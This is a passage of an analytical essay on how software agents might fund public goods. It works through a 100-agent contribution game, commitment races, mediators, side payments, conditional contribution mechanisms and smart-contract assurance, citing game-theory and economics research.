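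Transparent programs can select one of these equilibria by naming the agents that will give. In the 100-agent game, the programs could name 90 agents, each of which gives only if the other 89 will. A named agent gets 4.5 by giving and 1 by refusing, so it gives. The other ten get 5.5 each. If all the named programs work, the contract succeeds every time instead of 58% of the time. The ten unnamed agents can be unreadable, unreliable or hostile without affecting the result.

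People do something similar when they can talk. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) offered small groups a good that they would receive only if enough members made a fixed contribution. Groups that could communicate decided who would contribute, and every group that did so obtained the good. Groups that could not communicate failed 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of the successful ones collected more than they needed. Van de Kragt and colleagues think naming contributors worked because each of them knew that the good depended on every named contribution. They expect this to become harder as groups grow.

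A list does not protect against errors by the agents on it. If each of 90 named agents has an independent 1% chance of failing to give, all 90 give only about 40% of the time. Adding substitutes doesn't solve this. If a reserve automatically replaced any named agent that refused, the named agent would no longer be pivotal, and it would get 5.5 by refusing instead of 4.5 by giving.

The owners could also disagree over who goes on the list. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 agents out of 100, and every owner prefers a list that leaves out its own agent, because being left out is worth 1 unit to that owner. The agents could choose the list by random draw, perhaps using the shared random numbers that Cooper and colleagues propose. Before the draw, each agent would expect 4.6 on average. This is less than the 5 it would get if all 100 gave, but if a project needs exactly 90 contributions,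 leaving out ten agents wastes nothing. The programs would have to commit to the result before they knew it. An agent might also try to stay off the list by refusing before anyone draws it up.

### Cutting gifts one refusal at a time

Instead of cancelling everything after one refusal, the programs can reduce their gifts just enough to make refusing unprofitable. As with the mild threat described earlier, the number of gifts the others must withhold in the 100-agent game is the refuser's gain divided by what each withheld gift costs it:

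(1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 19 gifts.

A slightly larger cut makes the agent strictly prefer to give. Each refusal removes 20 units from the fund, including the refuser's own unit, so 100 − 20k units remain after k refusals. The fund reaches zero at the fifth refusal.

If the return per unit is r, each refusal must remove 1/r units in total, so the fund of a group of N agents is empty after rN refusals. Funding therefore stops when a share r of the group refuses, which is 5% in the 100-agent game.

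This calculation assumes that the agents still giving each give a full unit. Suppose instead that units are divisible and all the remaining participants reduce their gifts equally. After the first refusal, the other 99 give about 0.81 each. The next agent to refuse saves only 0.81 units instead of 1, so a smaller cut is enough to deter it. If T is the total after k refusals, one more refusal reduces it to

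T × [1 − 20 / (100 − k)].

| Refusals | Total under unanimity | Some agents stop giving, the rest give a full unit | All remaining agents reduce their gifts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.9 |

With equal cuts, funding continues past 5% but shrinks quickly. After ten refusals, only about 9.5 units are left. In a large group, if a share s of the agents refuse, about (1 − s)^(1/r) of the fund remains. When r is small and s equals r, this is about 37%. The return per unit is therefore still a good guide to how many refusals the group can withstand.

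Both versions are much less fragile than unanimity. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing, the average total is about 37 units under unanimity, 80 if some agents stop giving entirely and 82 if everyone reduces their gifts equally. Agents also don't need to estimate their chance of being pivotal, because almost every refusal reduces the fund, however many others have refused. Agents don't gain by refusing together either. If two do so under the 100 − 20k rule, each gets 4.

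The two versions distribute the loss differently. After one refusal, the 19 agents that stop giving still get 5, while the 80 that continue get 4. With equal cuts, all 99 get about 4.19. The first version therefore needs an order in which agents may stop giving, and owners can disagree about that order, as they can about a list of contributors. Both versions also require the programs to agree on how many agents have refused. Buterin and colleagues suggest a related arrangement in which contributors submit schedules showing how much they would give depending on what others give, and an automated system calculates an outcome consistent with all the schedules.

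The size of the cut needed to deter a refusal depends on what the good is worth to the potential refuser. An agent that gets back 0.04 per unit instead of 0.05 will refuse unless the others would respond by withholding 24 gifts. If the programs set the cut at 24 to be safe, each refusal removes 25 units, including the refuser's own gift, and the fund runs out after four refusals instead of five.

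Larger groups gain less from this rule than they might expect. The number of refusals a group can tolerate, rN, equals the total benefit that one gift creates, which is 5 units in the 100-agent game. If a group of 1,000 agents had a return of 0.005 per unit, a gift would still create 5 units of benefit, and the fund would still run out after five refusals. In Forethought's example, 100 million people value shared spending at 0.001% of private spending, so each gift creates 1,000 units of benefit and the limit is 1,000 refusals, or one person in 100,000. If one in 1,000 refused or made a mistake, the fund would have almost nothing left even with equal cuts, although full participation would give everyone a benefit of 1,000 for a payment of 1.

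## Committing first, staying unreadable and changing one's own values

A rule that cuts gifts after each refusal deters an agent only if the others have already bound themselves to it. Suppose one of the 100 agents refuses first, publicly and irreversibly. The other 99 then choose their programs knowing that no threat can reverse the refusal. They do best to submit programs that give whenever the other 98 do, which yields 4.95 for each of them and 5.95 for the refuser.

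### A race to refuse

Other agents can copy the refuser. As long as at least 21 agents remain, they gain by funding the good among themselves, since 21 gifts return 1.05 to each agent. Up to 79 agents can therefore refuse. If 79 do, each refuser ends up with 2.05, and the group's total payoff is 184, compared with 500 if everyone gives and 100 if nobody does.

Early commitment raises the participation problem again, before anyone submits a program. Saijo and Yamato's agents compare 5 with 5.95 when they decide whether to join a mechanism, and agents that can commit early make the same comparison.

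In *Not It*, McEvoy analyses such a race in a game with payoffs of the same form. Each agent chooses when to decide whether to join a coalition, and everyone sees each decision immediately. The coalition funds the good only if it reaches the smallest size at which its members profit. In equilibrium, agents opt out until just enough remain to form a coalition of that size, and those remaining agents join.

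McEvoy tested this with groups of ten students, observing 52 group decisions in each of two versions. When a coalition needed three members, one formed 96% of the time, and most of the students who decided early chose to join. When it needed six, which made free-riding more attractive, one formed only 62% of the time, and most of the early decisions were refusals. Every failure happened because too many students opted out of a deal that would have benefited all of them. The 100-agent game, where 21% of the group must give, is closer to the three-member version, in which students did not race to opt out.

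The race does more damage when agents cannot see one another refuse. Suppose all 100 decide at the same moment whether to bind themselves to refuse, and the ones that stay free fund the good if there are at least 21 of them. If every agent refuses with the same probability, equilibrium requires

0.05 × Pr(X = 20) = 0.95 × Pr(X ≥ 21),

where X is the number of other agents that stay free. The left side is the gain from staying free when exactly 20 others do, and the right side is the loss when the others would have funded the good anyway. The solution is for each agent to refuse with a probability of about 98.7%. On average only one or two agents stay free, so the group practically never funds anything.

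AI safety researchers call this situation a commitment race. Each agent gains by committing before the others do, even if that leaves it little time to think, and commitments that agents make without knowing each other's can be disastrous in combination. In the two-agent example from earlier sections, if both agents rush to commit to giving nothing, they end up with none of the good.

### Hiding, ignoring and dating commitments

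Encryption can make the choice of programs effectively simultaneous. Each agent submits an encrypted program, and all the programs are decrypted together. But this protects only agents that want secrecy. An agent that refuses to contribute wants the others to react to its refusal, so it can publish a binding refusal before the deadline.

The other agents could decline to read early commitments. If 99 agents choose their programs without reading anything the hundredth has published, the hundredth gains nothing by refusing early, because their programs will detect the refusal when they run and reduce their gifts. Ignoring commitments is harder for agents that can predict one another, since they may infer a commitment that nobody has announced. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can resist such influence by not simulating the other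 side until it has committed itself. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposal might help prevent disaster in the narrower case where both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly.

A fixed order of moves is not a general solution either. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies players who make voluntary, unconditional commitments in an order that a mediator sets without knowing the payoffs. It finds a type of order that can produce an efficient outcome in every two-player game, but proves an impossibility result for four or more players.

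Programs could also withhold 20 gifts after any refusal, no matter when the agent made it. An agent that expects this gets 4.95 by refusing early and 5 by taking part, so it takes part. But agents that choose their programs after the refusal would rather excuse it, because they get 4.95 each by excusing it and 4.15 on average by punishing it. The rule therefore deters early refusals only if the others adopted it even earlier, or if everyone can tell that they will follow it even though punishing leaves them worse off. Some agents might be built to act on whatever policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent would gain nothing by refusing early against them, but to be deterred, it would have to know how they were built before it refused.

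### The option not to commit

An agent may prefer not to submit a program. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, include this option in a model of commitment devices. A device can be a lawyer, a newspaper advertisement, a program or anything else that selects its owner's action in response to the other player's device. It responds to the other device rather than to the action that device selects, which avoids the contradictions that conditional promises can create.

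Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if it lets each player take any action without committing. For every action, the player must have a neutral device that meets two conditions:

- **Unconditioned play.** The neutral device takes that action whatever device the other player has chosen.
- **Private play.** The other player's devices respond to all neutral devices in the same way, so they cannot react to the action behind one.

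Others can thus see that an agent has not committed, even if it hides what it will do. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorcing couple can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or no lawyer at all. A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse without a lawyer, even if she intends to cooperate. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

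Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a voluntary set of devices for which a folk theorem holds. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs covers outcomes that require a joint lottery. The players conduct this lottery by combining random numbers, much as Cooper and colleagues suggest. Kalai and colleagues add that the technique extends to larger groups if the players who punish a deviator can coordinate their actions.

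"Voluntary" has a weaker meaning here than in Saijo and Yamato's work. Kalai and colleagues guarantee that an agent can stay out, but not that the others will still give if it does. In the 100-agent game, an agent without a device still has its unit, but it gets nothing more if the other 99 devices give only when all 100 agents have committed.

### What to do about an unreadable agent

A self-interested agent that stays unreadable is easy to predict. Nobody can react to what it does with its unit, so it gains 0.95 by keeping the unit, whatever the others' programs do. The others should therefore treat unreadability as a refusal to give and withhold 20 gifts in response. The agent then gets 5 by being readable and 4.95 by staying unreadable, so it prefers to reveal its program if it can.

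The threat serves no purpose against an agent that cannot make itself readable, such as a large neural network. Withholding 20 gifts leaves the other 99 worse off by an average of about 0.80 each. They would do better to leave such an agent off the list of contributors. But if programs excuse every agent that nobody can read, owners have a reason to write tangled code. One safeguard is to excuse only agents that were unreadable before anyone proposed the scheme.

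Agents that others cannot read can also take part if their commitments are visible and enforced. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that earlier schemes make agents reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. In their game, each agent announces an action it is willing to take, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, an enforcement system carries out the plan. If any agent declines, all are free to act independently. A neural network can take part because the other agents need to trust only the enforcement system. Zhu and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and both players prefer it to the other equilibria.

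In the 100-agent game, an agent that declines the plan frees the other 99 to keep their units, so it gets 1 instead of 5. This assumes the plan gets only one attempt. If the other 99 can immediately propose a new plan without the agent that declined, they will, and that agent gets 5.95.

Commitments that others cannot see at all are more disputed. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly instructing a representative could not really change a game's equilibrium. In 1993, Fershtman and Kalai argued that such instructions could change payoffs drastically if the players' strategies must also be optimal after unexpected moves.

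### Threats that their authors want to cancel

After a refusal, the agents that made the threat usually regret it. A contract may not hold them to it, because the parties can cancel it if they all agree. If 99 agents have signed a contract to give nothing after a refusal, each would get 4.95 instead of 1 if they cancelled it. A threat of this kind must therefore bind the agents that made it even when they all want to be released, as a program that nobody can replace does.

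Milder threats differ in how well they survive renegotiation. The table compares four ways in which the 99 might respond to one refusal.

| Response | Refuser's payoff | Payoff of agents that still give | Payoff of agents that stop giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 give | 5.95 | 4.95 | – |
| 20 agents stop giving | 4.95 | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| All 99 reduce their gifts equally, by 20 units in total | 4.95 | 4.15 | – |
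| All 99 stop giving | 1 | – | 1 |

If everyone has reduced their gifts equally, all 99 gain by going back to full gifts, so they would agree to cancel the threat. If 20 particular agents have stopped giving instead, those 20 gain nothing by resuming, because they get 4.95 either way. If only 19 have stopped, each would lose 0.05 by resuming, so they would object, but the refuser would then get exactly 5 and be indifferent between refusing and joining. A threat that has particular agents stop giving is therefore harder to renegotiate than one that reduces everyone's gifts equally. Even that threat fails if the agents can pay one another, because the 79 that still give would each gain 1 if the other 20 resumed, and could easily compensate them.

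People seem less willing to drop a threat than the theory assumes. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) cites a 2009 experiment by Kosfeld and others in which groups of four could set up an institution to fund a public good. Subjects were reluctant to set one up if someone stayed out, and about 75% of the successful institutions included all four players.

### Staying out of the negotiations

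In *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), Paltseva and Ellingsen study what happens when players can choose whether to negotiate. Those who take part propose contracts and decide which ones to sign, and a contract takes effect only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it signs. The model assumes that players never fail to sign a contract that would benefit them all. With two players, the outcome is always efficient. With more than two, some games have only inefficient equilibria, because players stay out of the negotiations and free-ride on the contracts that the others sign. Two players can't free-ride this way, because when one stays out, the other has nobody to sign with.

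In their example, as Okada restates it, four players have M units each, and every unit given returns 0.4 units to each player. If all four negotiate, they agree to give everything and each gets 1.6M. If one stays out, the other three still agree to give everything, since each then gets 1.2M instead of M, and the player who stayed out gets 2.2M. A second player would not want to stay out as well, because the remaining two would get only 0.8M each by giving everything and so would not sign an agreement.

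All four can still gain if the outsider now agrees to give too, which would raise their total payoff from 5.8M to 6.4M. If they split the gain equally, the outsider gets 2.35M and the others get 1.35M each. In the 100-agent game, the same procedure raises the outsider's payoff from 5.95 to 5.99 and everyone else's from 4.95 to 4.99. The good gets full funding, but initially staying out has become even more profitable, and every agent would like to be the one that does it.

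Okada nevertheless finds that repeated renegotiation can lead everyone to join from the start. In his model, outsiders may join at the beginning of each round. A randomly chosen participant then proposes a contract, which replaces the existing one if all participants accept. After each round, there is a small probability that negotiations end and the current contract becomes final. Okada proves that if this probability is low enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which all players join in the first round.

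The reason is that participants lose very little by waiting. If one player stays out, the others expect it to join in the next round and everyone to split the gains from full cooperation. They will sign an interim contract only if it improves their own position in that later bargain. Since the total is fixed, whatever they gain comes from the outsider. If no such contract exists, they sign nothing, and the outsider gains nothing by staying out. Their threat to sign nothing is therefore credible without any binding commitment.

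This depends on the outsider being unable to rule out joining later. If an agent can bind itself never to join, the others have no reason to wait and do best to sign without it. The ability to commit, which makes threats credible in a program game, can therefore undo Okada's solution. Okada also proves the stronger result that all players eventually join in every equilibrium of a certain type, but this requires each additional member to increase the group's total payoff. In his public goods example, each unit contributed returns more than half a unit to every player, so any two players gain by cooperating. The result does not cover the 100-agent game, where the first 20 members gain nothing from one another.

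Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest a different remedy, in which individuals do not own all their actions. If the agents' money were in a joint account that no agent could withdraw from alone, an agent that stayed out of the negotiations could no longer keep its unit. This works by removing part of the freedom to stay out.

### Ceasing to value the good

An agent might also escape a deal by changing what it wants. Forethought considers this the most fundamental problem for voluntary funding, because it arises even among perfectly rational agents whose preferences everyone can read. A contract designer can offer such agents a contract that goes to exactly those who would gain from it, require all of them to sign, and expect them all to accept.

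An agent that foresees this offer can modify itself to stop valuing the good. It will then predictably refuse to pay, so the designer leaves it out of the contract and the others fund the good without it. The agent is better off by the values it used to have. Every other agent has the same incentive, so Forethought concludes that they would all modify themselves and the deal would collapse.

In the 100-agent game, modifying itself gives an agent the same payoffs as refusing early. Measured by its former values, it gets 5.95 by modifying itself and 5 by taking part. The modification also makes its refusal more credible, because an agent that gets nothing from the good has no reason to reverse it. If agents can see one another's modifications, total collapse does not follow, because once 79 have stopped valuing the good, each of the remaining 21 would lose by doing the same. If they all have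 to decide at once, the calculation for the blind race applies and Forethought's conclusion is almost exactly right.

Changing its values is also profitable for an agent only if the change is transparent to the designer. If the designer cannot see it, the designer will still include the agent in a contract that requires every signature. The agent will refuse to sign, the contract will fail, and the agent will be 4 units worse off by its former values.

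The possible gain depends on the size of the group's surplus. In Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, if a galaxy spent on the shared good is worth 1 to every owner and a galaxy kept for private projects is worth 1,000 to its owner, each person gets 1,000,000 when everyone takes part. Someone who changes values and keeps their galaxy while the others contribute gets 1,000,999 by their former values, a gain of only about 0.1%. If the deal collapses, everyone gets 1,000.

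Changing values therefore stops paying if it creates more than a small risk of collapse. With N agents and a return of r on each unit given, the critical probability is

(1 − r) / (r(N − 1)).

This is about 19% in the 100-agent game and 0.1% in the galaxy example. The modification may have other downsides. Someone who stops caring about distant poverty, for instance, will no longer vote or campaign against it. If such side effects matter even 0.1% as much as the deal itself, modification leaves the owner of a galaxy worse off.

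### Conditioning on an agent's past

As a remedy, Forethought proposes that the designer commit in advance to offering the contract to everyone who has ever valued the good. An agent that changes its values will still receive the offer and refuse it, which stops the deal. That outcome is worse by the agent's original values, so it has no reason to change them.

Programs can apply a less drastic version by withholding just enough gifts for each agent that used to value the good and now refuses to pay. In the galaxy example, each such refusal would have to remove slightly more than 1,000 galaxies from the fund, including the refuser's own. The fund would run out if roughly 1,000 people, or one in a thousand, refused. Some people will change their minds for innocent reasons, such as hearing a better argument, and programs that can't tell why someone's values changed would have to punish them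 too.

The programs need reliable records of what each agent valued in the past, because checking only present values does not work. If programs excuse every agent that is now indifferent to the good, every agent has a reason to become indifferent. If they punish every indifferent agent, they also punish those that never valued the good, and no punishment can induce those agents to pay. Even reliable records are not enough if an owner can transfer its money to a newly built agent with no past, so the rule has to track the money as well as the agent.

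The task is more manageable with a cut-off date. The programs could base each agent's obligations on the values it held on that date, so that later changes would not excuse it. Agents that anticipate the scheme will try to change their values before the cut-off, so a designer will try to choose a date before anyone thought of doing so. But reliable records of agents' values may not exist for a date that early.

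Forethought describes the result as a commitment race between designers and potential funders. If the designer commits first, modification backfires. If an agent has already modified itself irreversibly, the designer faces the same choice as the 99 agents after an early refusal. Insisting on the agent's signature leaves the others with 1 each, and excusing it gives them 4.95. A designer that expects to excuse such an agent gives agents a reason to modify themselves before it commits. Forethought suspects the problem may have no solution.

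Software agents make the problem harder in one respect. A person who stops valuing a good gives up something they cared about, but an owner who sends an agent to negotiate can keep their own values and build an agent that doesn't value the good. The agent will truthfully show that it never has, and its history will confirm this. To close the loophole, the programs would have to condition on what the owner values, which the agent's code need not reveal.

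## Mediators, side payments and binding contracts

An agent's code may not show what its owner values, and the code of a large neural network shows little that others can use. Agents can instead rely on something outside themselves, such as a third party that acts for them, a promise of payment or an automatic contract. Others then have to check only a published rule and whatever enforces it.

### Delegating to a mediator

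A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule in acting for whoever delegates to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied mediators that have no power over agents that don't delegate. Each agent first decides whether to delegate. The mediator then chooses an action for each agent that did, and the other agents act for themselves.

Suppose a mediator in the 100-agent game publishes a rule that it will contribute every agent's unit if all 100 delegate, and will otherwise keep its clients' units for them. If the other 99 delegate, an agent gets 5 by delegating and 1 by refusing. If another agent refuses, the mediator keeps the agent's unit, which is what the agent would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than refusing. Leaving as a group doesn't help, because 99 agents that left together and funded the good would get only 4.95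 each.

This rule has the same effect as the exact-copy program, since the other 99 agents keep their units if one refuses. But the agents don't have to read one another's code, so a neural network can delegate as easily as a ten-line program, and a stray space in an agent's code doesn't prevent cooperation. The mediator also has a list of who delegated before it acts, so it needs no proofs or simulations.

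*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) reports two results from Monderer and Tennenholtz. A mediator needs no information from its clients beyond their decision to join, and in every symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff with an equilibrium in which everyone delegates. A mediator also works in the two-agent example from earlier sections, although that game is not symmetric. It can pay both Lindahl shares if both agents delegate. If only agent 2 delegates, it can contribute at most 1.83 units on agent 2's behalf, and if only agent 1 delegates, at most 1.53 on agent 1's behalf.

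A mediator, like a set of programs, cannot push an agent below its stand-alone payoff. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues therefore rank mediators below a central authority in what they can achieve. Everyone refusing the mediator also remains an equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about both mediators and contracts, which they tested on language models.

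### A mediator that does its best for whoever joins

The mediator's rule has to be harsher than the clients would like. Ivanov and colleagues show this with three agents that hold 1 unit each. The game doubles every gift and divides it equally among the three. If the mediator maximises its clients' total payoff, it gives both clients' units as soon as two agents delegate. Compared with nobody giving, the two clients then gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

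This is Saijo and Yamato's participation problem again. In the 100-agent game, the same kind of mediator would contribute on behalf of its clients even if it had only 21, so the other 79 agents could free-ride.

Ivanov and colleagues address this by making the mediator give less reliably when an agent hasn't joined. If it gives for two clients only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, the same as from joining. In the 100-agent game, a mediator with 99 clients could give all their units with about 81% probability. An agent that refused to join would then expect 1 + 0.81 × 4.95, or about 5.

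They tested this by training the mediator and the agents together through trial and error. One version of the mediator learned to maximise its clients' total payoff. The other was also penalised for leaving outsiders better off than they would have been as clients, which is close to the voluntary participation condition. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
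|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator that maximises its clients' payoffs | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Mediator with the penalty | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

In the 25-agent game, agents delegated to the first mediator 12% of the time and to the second 93% of the time. In the three-agent game, the second mediator contributed on behalf of two clients 77% of the time, close to the theoretically recommended 75%.

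These mediators could not change their rule after a refusal. A mediator that took instructions from its clients would be no more credible than a contract its signatories can cancel, so it must be independent enough to turn down even their unanimous requests. It must also control their units, so that no client can delegate and then withhold payment.

### Promising to pay for other people's gifts

Agents can also change one another's incentives with money. Radio stations, for example, often raise funds by announcing that a donor will match listeners' gifts. Economists since Joel Guttman in 1978 have shown that matching can produce efficient contributions. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether people who could promise any kind of payment would choose promises that lead to efficient contributions.

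In their model, all players first announce binding promises of the form "if these actions occur, I will pay you this amount", and then choose their actions. The main example has two players, A and B, who can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
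| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium, since a player who stops contributing saves 2 but loses a payment of 2.

But A can do better than make this promise. Suppose B still offers 2, but A instead offers B 1.10 for every contribution, whether A or B makes it. A would now have to pay B for A's own contribution, so B can be sure that A won't contribute. B's best response is to contribute alone, which leaves B with 0.10 and A with 2.90. B could gain from the same change, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

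Jackson and Wilkie's general test uses the solo payoff, which is the most a player could secure if nobody else could make promises. With two players, an outcome can pass only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. In this example the solo payoffs are 3 each, or 6 in total, but the players can reach a total of only 4, so no efficient outcome passes.

Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. If mutual contribution gives each player 3, mutual refusal gives each 1, and a lone contributor gets 0 while the other player gets 4, the solo payoffs are again 3 each. Both players can now get 3 at once, and Jackson and Wilkie find that promises can support full contribution.

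### Why three players can do what two cannot

With three or more players, promises can support any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game, because players can post bonds against their own behaviour. A player does this by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it takes a certain action. If there is only one opponent, that opponent can cancel the promise by offering to pay M back. With two opponents, either one would have to pay back 2M to cancel it while receiving only M.

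In the 100-agent game, each agent could promise to pay 0.01 to each of the other 99 if it keeps its unit while all of them give. An agent that does so would then gain 0.95 from keeping its unit but pay out 0.99. If everyone has made this promise, everyone giving is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium no agent has to pay.

An agent that promises nothing cannot free-ride. It will keep its unit, which releases the other 99 agents from their promises, so they keep theirs too and it gets 1. It also can't profit by paying the others to give, because each would want at least 0.95 for a gift worth 0.05 to the first agent.

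The condition "while all of them give" is essential. If the 99 promised to pay whenever they kept their units, they would be committed to giving no matter what the last agent did, and that agent could keep its own unit and get 5.95. Promises of payment therefore need the same conditional structure as programs.

Jackson and Wilkie warn that this result depends on players acting separately. If all but one of the players can act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the analysis looks much more like the two-player case. Jackson and Wilkie consider the order of the promises largely unimportant, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain one type of efficiency more often when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

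The best promise can also be hard to compute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) prove in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that, for a leader who commits first, this problem is NP-hard with as few as two followers, so no known method is fast for every large game of this kind. This is not an obstacle in a game as symmetrical as the 100-agent one.

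### Many small promises

A player in Jackson and Wilkie's model can change the whole game with one large promise before anyone can react. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) prevents this with a four-step procedure that limits how much players can promise at a time.

1. Each player promises payments that depend on the outcome of the game, up to a cap of δ for each outcome. The money can go to other players, or the player can promise to burn it, which means destroying it.
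2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. They return to the first step only if all agree.
4. Otherwise, they play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

In the example with A and B, suppose the cap is 0.25. In each round, both players promise to burn another 0.25 if they fail to contribute while the other contributes. After eight rounds, each has promised to burn 2, so refusing while the other contributes yields 4 − 2 = 2, the same as contributing. They then stop adding promises and both contribute, so nobody burns anything.

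If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and contributes nothing. A would need five rounds to build up the promise of 1.10 that worked before, but B would end the process after the first. A promise of 0.25 is too small to make B contribute alone, so both end up with 0 or less.

Geffner and colleagues prove that the method works for almost any finite game. Let u_i be player i's payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the original game, and let x_i be a target payoff. Their theorem requires three things:

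- The target payoffs add up to the highest total the players can reach.
- Every player gains, so x_i > u_i for all i.
- The original equilibrium is non-degenerate. This means that any action a player does not use would leave that player strictly worse off, and that the equations fixing the players' probabilities remain solvable after small changes in the payoffs.

The procedure then has, for some cap δ, a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives every player exactly the target payoff. The last condition ensures that one round of promises cannot destroy the equilibrium that the players threaten to return to. In a counterexample, both players get 5 in the original equilibrium but are indifferent between two actions. However small the cap, one player can break the tie with a single round of promises and secure at least 9, leaving the other with 2.

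In the 100-agent game, all agents giving nothing is a non-degenerate equilibrium, because each gains 0.95 by keeping a unit instead of giving it. The theorem therefore covers a payoff of 5 for everyone, but also 400 for one agent and about 1.01 for each of the others, so the agents still have to choose among a very large number of equilibria. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal division of the gains. The number of rounds in their construction grows in proportion to the number of players, and a smaller cap requires more rounds.

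### Sharing whatever one receives

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a simpler promise, in which agents agree before the game to pass on a fixed proportion of their rewards. Suppose each of the 100 agents keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the other 99. By giving its unit, an agent lowers its own payoff by 0.95 and raises everyone else's by 0.05. After sharing, its net gain is

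−0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 − s.

Agents therefore gain from giving only if they keep less than 5% of what they receive. Willis and colleagues similarly find that in some games with many participants, agents would have to share almost all their rewards.

An agreement of this kind makes its signatories want to give, but it doesn't make anyone want to sign. If 99 agents sign and the agreement takes effect among them, they all give, and the agent that stayed out gets 5.95 and shares none of it. To remove this incentive to stay out, the agreement has to be void unless everyone signs.

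### Naming a number

Agents can also commit conditionally without a program or a payment. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) proposes letting agents make their contributions depend on the total that everyone gives. Reischmann wanted a mechanism that would lead agents to a good outcome as they adjusted to one another, whereas earlier designers had looked for mechanisms with good equilibria.

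*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reduced the message to a single number k. An agent that sends k agrees to give if at least k agents, itself included, give. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Repeated Public Goods* (Oechssler, 2019) describes a general version for gifts of any size, in which an agent offers x units if the total reaches y.

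Suppose the mechanism in the 100-agent game collects from the largest group whose conditions all hold. An agent that names 21 or more takes no risk, since 21 gifts return 1.05. Unlike exact-copy programs, the messages don't have to match. If half the agents name 21 and half name 100, all 100 give.

Whether a refuser can free-ride depends on the numbers the others choose. If everyone names 21, one agent can withdraw and collect 5.95. If everyone names 100, each agent is pivotal, but a single failure ends the funding. A mix of numbers can avoid both problems, for example if 21 agents name 100 and the other 79 name 78.

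| Who refuses | Gifts that remain | Refuser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | – |
| One of the 21 that named 100 | 79 | 4.95 |
| One of the 79 that named 78 | 78 | 4.90 |

Every refuser gets less than 5, and one failure costs the fund about a fifth of its money. This has the same effect as the rule of cutting about 20 gifts after a refusal, and it needs only one number from each agent. But agents that named 100 keep their units after someone else refuses, so every agent would rather name 100 than 78. If they all name 100, they are back to requiring unanimity.

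Reischmann and Oechssler model groups that play repeatedly. They assume that agents keep switching to messages that serve them better and choose only "unexploitable" messages, meaning those that carry no risk. They prove that every stable outcome is efficient under these assumptions.

The 100-agent game shows how a group might escape a poor outcome. Suppose 21 agents name 21 and give, while 79 refuse. A refuser loses nothing by offering to give if all 100 do, because its offer has no effect until the other refusers make the same one. Once all 79 have made this offer, everybody gives, and the former refusers each get 5 instead of 2.05.

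Reischmann and Oechssler tested the mechanism on people in two settings. In one, subjects all valued the good equally and knew this. In the other, their valuations differed and they had incomplete information. In both, every stable outcome matched the prediction, and subjects contributed significantly more than groups using the ordinary voluntary contribution mechanism. The results support the mechanism for groups that can learn over several rounds, but are weaker evidence for agents that meet once.

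### What a blockchain can enforce

All these devices need a way to make agents keep their commitments. Willis and colleagues observe that reputation is sometimes enough, while other situations need more concrete methods, such as legal contracts. Smart contracts are an obvious candidate for software agents.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and check. The contract can hold deposits, and the computers release the money only as its code allows. Anyone can read the code. Unless the code gives someone the power to amend it, not even its author can stop the contract or change its terms.

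In the 100-agent game, a contract could accept one unit from each of 100 listed accounts until a deadline. If all the deposits arrive, it sends the 100 units to the fund, and otherwise it returns them. This is an assurance contract that requires everyone to contribute, but the agents don't have to trust an entrepreneur to run it. It works even if the agents deposit one after another, because the last agent sees 99 deposits and gets 5 by depositing or 1 by not depositing.

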